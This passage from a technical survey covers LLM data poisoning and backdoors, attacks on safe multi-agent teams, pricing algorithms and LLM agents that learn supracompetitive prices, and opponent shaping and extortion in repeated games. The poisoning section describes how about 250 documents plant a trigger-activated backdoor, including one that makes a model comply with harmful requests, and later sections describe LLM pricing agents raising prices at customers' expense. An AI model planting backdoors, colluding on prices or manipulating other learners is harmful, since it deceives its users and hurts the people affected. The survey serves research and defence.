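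A server could also check updates against data it trusts. Karimireddy and colleagues note that differences between participants are no longer an obstacle if the server has the entire training set, but federated learning is meant to avoid collecting the data in one place.

### Poisoned documents

A participant that supplies training data can attack a model without forging a gradient, because a model that trains on a poisoned document computes the harmful gradient itself. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that data poisoning and gradient attacks are equivalent, which makes robust aggregation relevant even to a model that trains on one machine. Large language models learn from text on the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may participate in their training.

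*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

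Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a long run of gibberish. In models of every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents.

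For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could control about 0.27 percent of a typical training dataset by altering Wikipedia, roughly 1,700 times that share.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The poisoned examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

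The lower bound for shared training describes damage that shrinks with the faulty share δ. Like the guarantees for Krum and its successors, it concerns the model's error on honest data. Honest data don't contain the trigger, so the model can do well on all of them and still have a backdoor. The bound therefore doesn't show that backdoors do less damage when δ is small. Karimireddy and colleagues say their work concerns overall accuracy, and they describe defence against targeted backdoors as an open problem.

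Stricter aggregation would probably not solve this. A rule that removed the influence of any 250 documents in a vast dataset would also remove what the model learns from rare languages and little-known subjects. Filtering the data for suspicious text has limits too. Souly and colleagues point to an attack by Bouaziz and others that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without that prompt appearing in the training data.

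The experiments don't show that an attacker could do the same to a commercial model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, and they studied only simple behaviours. A backdoor that makes an agent carry out a complicated plan might need many more documents.

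### Compromised agents after training

Robust aggregation protects the training process, so it can't help if the attack comes after training. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of agents that had learned to cooperate within safety limits, as drones might learn to keep a minimum distance from one another. In their attack, an adversary slightly distorts what some of the agents observe, so those agents act on false information even though their policies haven't changed.

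The other agents can partly compensate for the affected one, for example by moving out of its way. The attack therefore selects its distortions assuming that the other agents will respond as well as they can. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it caused more safety violations than earlier attacks while the team's task reward stayed about the same, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have little warning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can make a team easier to attack, because agents that rely on one another to stay within shared limits behave more predictably.

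They also proved an upper limit on the additional safety violations. It grows in proportion to the size of the distortions and to the square of the number of compromised agents, so doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples it. The actual damage may grow more slowly, since this is only an upper limit and the analysis assumes an adversary who can see the state of the whole system and knows which algorithms the agents use. Still, the square reflects a real feature of such teams. If one drone drifts off course, its neighbour may have enough room to avoid it, but that room may be gone if the neighbour drifts too.

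## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A group of learning agents can do harm even if none of them is faulty or hostile. Suppose two shops each use a program that learns which prices bring in the most profit. Both programs may do this well and still settle on prices far above what competition would produce, at customers' expense. Economists call such prices supracompetitive, and they disagree about how learning programs reach them without communicating.

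### Why sellers undercut each other

In a simple example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 2 to supply. In every period, one customer orders from the cheaper seller, or splits the order if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 8, each earns half of 6, or 3. A seller that lowers its price to 7.90 gets the whole order and earns 5.90. The other seller then has the same reason to charge 7.80, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 2. At that point neither seller gains by changing its price alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If the products differ, some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer, and the equilibrium price is higher, though still below the monopoly price, which would maximize the sellers' combined profit.

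The calculation changes if the sellers meet repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose high prices earn each seller 5 a period, competition earns each 3, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns 8 once. After that the rival competes for good, so both earn 3 from then on. With a discount factor of γ, keeping prices high is at least as profitable as undercutting if

5 / (1 − γ) ≥ 8 + 3γ / (1 − γ)

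Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 5 ≥ 8 − 5γ, so high prices hold if γ is at least 0.6. At γ = 0.5, undercutting is worth 11 and keeping prices high is worth 10. At γ = 0.9, undercutting is worth 35 and keeping prices high is worth 50.

The punishment can be temporary. Undercutting gains a seller 3 at once, and each period of competition afterwards costs it 2. At γ = 0.95, one such period costs 1.9 after discounting, which is less than the gain, but two cost 3.7. Patient sellers can therefore return to high prices after two periods and still deter undercutting.

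Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on punishment of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) insist on this definition because high prices can also come from a failure to optimize. A seller that doesn't realize undercutting would raise its profit will keep its price high without any threat from its rival. Calvano and colleagues expected firms to abandon programs that made such mistakes, so they considered it important to show that the programs they studied did not.

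### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of slightly different products. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1) q₁, since each unit costs 1. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the 0.25 for how different they are. A smaller number would make customers quicker to switch to the cheaper seller. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents the option of buying from neither. In this market the competitive price is about 1.473, at which each seller earns 0.223 a period. The monopoly price is about 1.925, at which each earns 0.337.

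Each seller was a Q-learner that chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 entries. This one-period memory makes punishment possible, because a seller can charge less after a rival's price cut than after a normal period. The discount factor was 0.95. The exploration rate at time t was e^(−βt), so both sellers began by pricing at random and gradually stopped experimenting. Neither was programmed to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

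A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. No theorem guarantees that this will happen when the rival is also learning, but it did in nearly all sessions. Calvano and colleagues then measured the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. Full competition gives 0 and full monopoly gives 1. For example, an average profit of 0.320 gives (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85.

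Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for all of them. They then chose one combination to study more closely, ran 1,000 sessions with it, and afterward varied the market.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, standard version | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
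| One seller has half the other's costs | 76% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The last row supports the idea that the learners had found real strategies. Punishment can't deter sellers who care little about the future, and the learners in that row did price almost competitively. Most of their remaining 16 percent gain may come from rounding, because the exact competitive price wasn't among the 15 options, and rounding it up would alone give a gain of about 12 percent. Learners with no memory of past prices also stayed close to the competitive level.

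### What happened after a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment directly. They waited until the learners had settled, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both return to their learned behaviour. In many sessions both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78. By the demand formula, each earns 0.323 at that price, and a seller that cuts its price to about 1.6 earns 0.355 for one period. In the next period, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, to 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The low prices before they recovered cost the undercutting seller more than it had gained, reducing its discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

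After small forced price cuts, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence of punishment, since a system drifting back to its resting point shouldn't first move further away. They also calculated how much each learner could gain by responding better to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, neither learner could gain anything at the prices that actually occurred, and the average loss from not responding better was 0.2 percent over all sessions.

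With moderate exploration, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if sellers change prices every five minutes. Profits rose above the competitive level well before that, and firms could also train their programs in simulation. But what a program learns in simulation depends on the program it trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired learners from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

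### High prices from prices never tried

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) describes learning algorithms that had no memory of past prices and optimized only current profit. They therefore could not punish a rival for cutting its price, but many of them still charged four times the competitive price.

Asker and colleagues tested learners in the market with a cost of 2 and a single customer, who would pay up to 10. Each learner kept an estimate of the profit from each of 100 prices and always charged the price with the highest estimate. They compared three ways of updating these estimates. Under asynchronous updating, a learner corrects only the estimate for the price it has just charged, as in ordinary Q-learning. Under synchronous updating, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and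 corrects all of its estimates. The third method uses only the fact that customers don't buy more when the price rises, and corrects the estimates that conflict with this.

| Method of updating | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| All prices | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Prices that conflict with falling demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

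The 100 runs of each method differed only in the learners' random starting estimates. Synchronous learners reached the competitive price after about 105 periods, while the slowest asynchronous runs took about 4,600 to settle.

Asynchronous learners can get stuck at a high price. Suppose both charge 8 and earn 3 each. Either could earn 5.90 by charging 7.90, but one of them tried that earlier, when its rival was charging less, and sold nothing. If its estimate for 7.90 has fallen to 2, it keeps charging 8. It updates only the estimate for the price it charges, so the estimate for 7.90 stays at 2 forever. A synchronous learner would move that estimate a tenth of the way towards 5.90 each period. After three periods the estimate would be above 3, and the learner would undercut its rival.

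*Algorithmic Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, replies that Asker's learners and Calvano's explored differently. Asker's learners started with estimates above any possible profit, so they tried one price after another until they found one that did better than its estimate. Calvano's learners tried prices at random, and the paper maintains that asynchronous learners that explore this way do learn genuine collusion.

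*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) then added random exploration to its own learners. This lowered prices, but not to the competitive level, and the median final price was still 4.15 in the version with the most exploration. However, these learners explored for only 10,000 periods and then stopped abruptly, and their customers all bought from the cheaper seller, so the result doesn't show what would happen in Calvano's market. Prices above the competitive level were much less common with more sellers. With two sellers and no random exploration, every run ended above the competitive price, compared with about 12 percent of runs with five sellers and almost none with ten.

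When Asker and colleagues gave their learners memory and had them value future profits, even synchronous learners set prices above the competitive level, although well below those of asynchronous learners. Some of this increase arose because the learners expected lower profits after an undercut, as in the example with γ. But a large part remained in versions without memory, where punishment was impossible. Both explanations can therefore apply to the same market.

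How much this matters in practice depends on what information firms' pricing software has. Asker and colleagues point out that even a simple shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price learns something about demand at others, so they doubt that real pricing software updates its estimate only for the price it has charged. But to update its estimates for every price exactly, a program needs data on its rivals' prices and how customers respond to them.

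### Testing the learners with learning switched off

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of learners in Calvano's market, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. They reproduced the original result. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell after a forced undercut, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

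They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. A colluding rival should welcome this, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51. Both prices later recovered, as they did after an undercut. A rule that responds to every departure from the usual price could also produce this pattern, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't treat it as decisive on its own.

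The recovery has a simpler explanation. With learning switched off, the last two prices determine the next two, so the learners' tables fix the path that prices take from each of the 225 states. In 89 percent of pairs of learners, every state led to the same resting point or cycle, so prices will return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing, in 92 percent of sessions, and described it as the learners restarting cooperation. When the tables were filled with random numbers, prices also returned to their starting point 70 percent of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5.

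This also weakens the argument from small price cuts. Calvano and colleagues mention that when prices differ from the usual ones, the learners respond on average with a fairly competitive price. If so, low prices would follow almost any disturbance, including a small cut, even without any learned punishment.

Two more tests examined what individual learners had learned. In one, each learner faced a scripted rival that kept its price high until the learner undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. An agent that understood such threats would have left its price alone, but 77 percent of the learners undercut the rival within four periods and stayed in the resulting price war. In the other test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired learners from different runs, and prices fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

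Finally, they calculated the most profitable way to exploit each learner's partner. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported only 0.2 percent and concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit their learners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that earlier calculation as covering a seller that changes its price once and then returns to its old behaviour, whereas the best plan may keep deviating for many periods. Undercutting once loses money, and the learners had stopped exploring before they could discover the longer plan.

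The size of the gain is less certain, since it shrank to 10.4 percent when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they met Calvano's stopping rule. A real competitor would also struggle to find the best plan, because the calculation uses the rival's complete table.

The result may not extend to more capable learners. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied soft actor-critic algorithms, which usually rely on neural networks. In this study they could set any price instead of choosing from a list. In the successful simulations, punishment discouraged undercutting. When high prices had no such support, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent. By contrast, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can, with positive probability, reach high prices and keep them forever without any punishment. It seems that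 similar programs can either learn to collude in the economists' sense or get stuck at high prices, and you can't tell which from their prices alone.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would not be enough to prevent high prices, even if both sellers are good at maximizing profit.

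In their model, the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Over a long enough time, such an algorithm earns on average at least about as much as the seller would have earned by always charging the best fixed price against the same rival prices. The second seller then looks for a pricing policy that does well against this algorithm.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, customers will pay up to 1.00, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. In each period, the second seller charges 1.00 or 0.49 with equal probability. If the first seller charges 0.99, it sells half the time and earns 0.495 on average. To sell every time, it would have to charge 0.48, and would earn only 0.48. So it learns to charge 0.99. Customers then pay 0.99 half the time and 0.49 otherwise, for an average of 0.74, although the competitive price is at most 0.02.

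The second seller earns about 0.245 a period. It could earn 0.98 for a while by always charging 0.98, but the first seller would learn to charge 0.97 and the price would start to fall. The second seller's coin-tossing works by influencing what the first seller learns. It isn't a threat, because the second seller's prices never depend on what the first seller does.

The theorems guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but numerical evidence in the paper suggests at least about 74 percent, as in this example. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also showed that the sellers can be in equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by switching algorithms, when the first uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm and the second uses a suitable fixed mix of prices. Their result requires the sellers to behave differently. If both use common no-regret algorithms in this market, prices become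 competitive.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) responds that a regulator could still prevent this outcome by auditing both sellers. For each price a seller charged, the audit checks whether another price would have earned more on the same occasions. The coin-tossing seller fails, because its rival was charging 0.99 all along and a price of 0.98 would have earned four times as much. High prices can't persist if both sellers pass. A weaker test that only checks whether each seller did as well as the best single price in hindsight would not be enough, because both sellers can pass it and still keep prices high.

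### German petrol stations

Simulations can't establish how real firms' software behaves. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for an effect in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they searched each station's records for a sudden change in the features of its pricing that suggest an algorithm. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software spread.

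Comparing stations with and without the software would be misleading if, for example, stations that expected higher margins were more likely to buy it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a decision for the whole brand should depend less on conditions in any one town.

Adoption raised margins only where a station had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose when both adopted the software, but not when only one did. In an earlier working paper version of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimated the increase at 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent for pairs of stations that had both adopted.

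If the software had only estimated demand better, margins at isolated stations should have risen too. The results fit the idea that the programs weakened competition between stations, but the study can't show whether the programs punished undercutting, got stuck at high prices or followed rules that somebody had written. Prices may rise even without learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies language models and also reviews other evidence, reports Brown and MacKay's finding that prices rise for all sellers when some can change prices faster than others.

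### Language models that set prices

A firm can also use a large language model to set its prices. The model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice periods in the market, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. It adapts by reading the record of earlier prices and profits, while its parameters stay the same.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on language models can reach prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to collude, and that the wording of the prompt affects how high the prices go. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study autonomous collusion by such agents experimentally. They also stress that competitors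 may be able to exploit Q-learners, which makes language models more plausible candidates for use in real markets.

The high prices seem to depend on the agents being alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level, but that differences between the agents weakened this effect. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5-mini, a more recent commercial model. This is somewhat reassuring for markets where firms use different models, but less so if many firms buy the same one and give it similar instructions.

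When prompts in the same study told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell below the competitive equilibrium, almost to the cost of the product. This method can't be used on Q-learners, which don't take written instructions. Even for agents that do, the firm writes the prompt and has little reason to include an instruction that removes most of its profit. An authority could require the instruction, but it would have to check that firms kept it in and that the rest of the prompt didn't undermine it.

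### The legal position

Competition law in the United States and the European Union targets coordination between firms, which high prices alone do not prove. American courts have generally required an agreement under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. As *Learning to Charge More* explains, high prices set by autonomous algorithms that never communicate are therefore generally lawful. In one American case involving algorithms, by contrast, sellers of posters on Amazon had agreed on their prices and then written code to carry out the agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement, but it leaves firms free to adapt independently to their rivals' prices.

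Some economists would extend the law to algorithms that have learned to punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that such a test can easily mislead, because a test that only forced a price cut would have made their learners look like a cartel. A ban on punishment also would not cover the coin-tossing seller, whose prices never respond to its rival's.

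## Learners that influence what another learner learns

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn. The seller that charged 1.00 or 0.49 at random did this, profiting from what its rival learned from those prices. A malicious driver can do it by using his brake to teach the car behind him a dangerous habit. The other agent needn't be an adversary, and sometimes it benefits too.

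### A game in which the better action earns less

Even a very small game can produce an incentive to influence what another learner learns. In each of many rounds, a row player chooses Top or Bottom and a column player chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the row player's reward, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top earns the row player 1 more than Bottom, whatever the column player does. A row player that treats the column player as fixed therefore learns to play Top. The column player learns that Left is the better reply to Top, and both end up earning 1. Top and Left together form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

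If the row player keeps playing Bottom instead, the column player learns to choose Right, and the row player earns 2. Playing Bottom lowers the row player's payoff at first and raises it only after the column player has changed its policy, so an analysis that holds that policy fixed counts only the loss.

The row player can do better still by mixing its actions. The column player prefers Right as long as the row player chooses Bottom more than half the time. If the row player chooses Bottom on a random 51 percent of rounds, it earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average, and the column player earns 0.51. The column player loses almost half its reward, even though Right is its better action.

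### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that something similar is possible in almost any two-player game. They call the player who does the shaping the optimizer and the other one the learner. Write aₜ and bₜ for their actions in round t, and u for the learner's reward. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

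Regret = max_b Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

The first sum is what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the optimizer. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T. The coin-tossing seller exploited an algorithm of this kind.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value V, the most the optimizer could earn in a single round if it announced its mix of actions beforehand and the learner chose the best reply, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor. In the game above, V is 2.5. Deng and colleagues showed that against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can average as close to V per round as it likes in the long run, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well. The optimizer has to know the learner's rewards to work out the mix,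 but not which algorithm the learner uses.

The proof uses the column player's regret to limit how often it can have chosen Left. When the row player chooses Bottom 51 percent of the time, Right earns the column player 0.51 and Left earns 0.49, so every choice of Left adds 0.02 to its regret. If its regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it can have chosen Left in at most 50,000 of them. The row player then averages at least 2.39. The row player doesn't have to announce its mix and make the announcement credible, as a leader in economic theory usually does, because the column player learns the mix from experience.

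V is also the most an optimizer can earn if the two players' rewards always add up to the same number, or if the learner has only two actions. The same limit holds if the learner passes a stricter test called swap regret, which compares each action with the alternatives in the rounds where the learner chose that action. The proposed audit of pricing algorithms makes the same comparison for prices.

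When none of these conditions holds, the optimizer can sometimes earn much more than V. Deng and colleagues considered mean-based learners, which nearly always choose the action with the highest total reward so far. Several standard no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, work this way. Here is their example, with one payoff rounded and the optimizer's reward first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
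|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The next table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned by then.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

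The learner picks Left until about round 550 and Right from then on. Middle is by far the best reply to Bottom, but its total fell so low during the 500 rounds of Top that it catches up only at the end. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner finishes with a total of 0, which is also the most that any single action would have earned, so its regret is zero and the guarantee holds. But playing Middle in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450 in those rounds. Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret counts this loss.

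Designers can convert a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. This stops the optimizer from getting more than V, but it can still get V. In the two-by-two game, the column player has only two actions, so any no-regret algorithm already has no swap regret, and the row player can still hold the column player to 0.51.

Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is harder than following the plan just described. Deng and colleagues described the problem as steering the learner's running totals through a space with one dimension per action, and left open whether anyone could compute the best route. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examine how hard this planning is.

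### Adding the other agent's next step to the gradient

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built shaping into the learning rule itself. Their method, LOLA, is for agents that improve their policies by following a gradient. Write θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' policy parameters and V¹ and V² for their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner takes steps of size δ in the direction that raises its own reward:

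θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₁ means the gradient with respect to agent 1's parameters, and θ² stays fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximize the reward it will get after agent 2 has taken its own next step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). It assumes that agent 2 is an ordinary learner with step size η:

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

If this step is small, then approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

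Agent 1 can influence the right-hand side through Δθ², because what agent 2 learns depends on θ¹. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

In the extra term, ∇₂V¹ measures how agent 1's reward changes when agent 2 changes its policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product moves agent 1 towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1. The full derivative has one more part, because ∇₂V¹ also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues left that part out to concentrate on how agent 1 shapes agent 2's learning.

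The two-by-two game makes a good test. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses Bottom and q the probability that the column player chooses Right. Then

V¹ = 1 + 2q − p and V² = 1 − p − q + 2pq

The ordinary step changes p by −δ, so the row player always moves towards Top. For the extra term, the derivative of V¹ with respect to q is 2, and the mixed derivative of V² is also 2, which gives 4δη. The whole step is δ(4η − 1). The row player therefore moves towards Bottom if η is greater than 0.25. (The part that Foerster and colleagues left out is zero in this game.)

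If the column player learns more slowly than that, a LOLA agent that accounts for the slower rate plays Top like everyone else. A patient row player would still benefit from teaching a slow column player, but LOLA looks only one learning step ahead.

The standard test for such methods is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Foerster and colleagues used, both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. In any single round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But over many rounds, players can reward and punish each other. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action.

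The table shows average rewards per round when the agents could compute their gradients exactly and choose their actions according to the previous round.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners learned to defect against each other. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agents instead account for how their own behavior affects the other agent's next learning update. In a separate set of 50 runs, two LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for ordinary pairs. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17 per step, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −2.

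In the middle row, the LOLA agent earned more than its partner, but the ordinary learner also did better than it would have with another ordinary learner. Either agent gains by switching to LOLA, whichever method the other one uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that expects its opponent to be using LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than plain LOLA did, so they found no sign of an arms race. However, they tested only gradient-based methods, and they expected that some method could exploit LOLA too, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium strategy.

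LOLA needs a lot of information. The agents in these experiments could read each other's parameters. In a harder game, two agents collected coins of two colours. Each agent had its own colour and lost points when the other took a coin of that colour. LOLA agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. Agents that had to estimate the parameters by watching each other play did so about 60 percent of the time, and ordinary learners took any coin they could reach.

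LOLA's assumption about how the other agent learns also causes problems. According to *COLA* (2022), LOLA is inconsistent whenever the opponent isn't an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents interact, each acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also attributes LOLA's failures to acting as if the opponent will comply. It proposes a more stable method that, among other changes, restores the part of the derivative missing from LOLA.

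### Extortion

Tit-for-tat treats both players alike, but Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that don't. One player can force a fixed, unfair relation between the two scores, whatever the opponent does. With s₁ for the extortioner's average reward and s₂ for the opponent's, and with the same payoffs as before, the relation is

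s₁ + 2 = χ (s₂ + 2)

Each player gets −2 when both defect, so each bracket is a player's surplus over mutual defection. If χ is 3, the extortioner's surplus is always three times the opponent's. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, as in the following strategy.

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
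| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. Working through the table, the extortioner cooperates in a share 5y/7 of rounds, and the average rewards are

s₁ = −2 + 9y/7 and s₂ = −2 + 3y/7

The opponent's reward rises steadily with y, so any learner that follows its own gradient, or repeats what has worked, will cooperate more and more until y reaches 1. It then earns −1.57 and the extortioner earns −0.71. The opponent would have earned −1 if both had cooperated, but every change it made increased its reward. Press and Dyson therefore conclude that an opponent that only adapts does best by giving in to the extortion.

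To get better terms, the opponent would have to refuse to cooperate at all. This would lower its own payoff by 0.43 per round and the extortioner's by 1.29, so refusing could work if the extortioner were also willing to adapt. But an ordinary learner would not see this, because it has no model of the extortioner's position.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads. The paper finds that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation to emerge.

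Longer memory removes part of this weakness. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), the best strategies in a large collection cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. A strategy that remembers only one round cannot do this. An evaluator who tested one of these strategies only against strong opponents would see it cooperate and miss that it exploits weak ones.

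### Shaping without knowing the learning rule

A LOLA agent needs a formula for the other agent's next policy update. Later methods let the shaper learn by trial and error how the other agent responds. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains that M-FOS, one of these methods, treats a long stretch of the other agent's training as a single episode. The two agents play a game, the other agent updates its policy, they play again, and so on. The shaper tries to maximize its total reward over all the games, so it may lose early ones if that teaches the other agent to play in a way that earns the shaper more reward later.

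For a shaper, the other agent's learning rule is part of the environment. As long as that rule stays fixed, the shaper faces a single-agent problem and can use ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a weaker assumption than the one in the earlier single-agent analysis, which required the other agent's policy to be fixed, but it also fails if the other agent is a shaper.

M-FOS uses one policy to play and another to do the shaping. Its successor, Shaper, combines them in a single network that remembers earlier games. Meulemans and colleagues kept the single network and corrected how it assigns credit. Learners usually play a batch of B games in parallel and update once on all of them, so one action by the shaper has only a small effect on the update. But that update then affects all B games. The credit for an action should therefore be

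(1/B) × (reward in the rest of the current game) + (average later reward over all B games)

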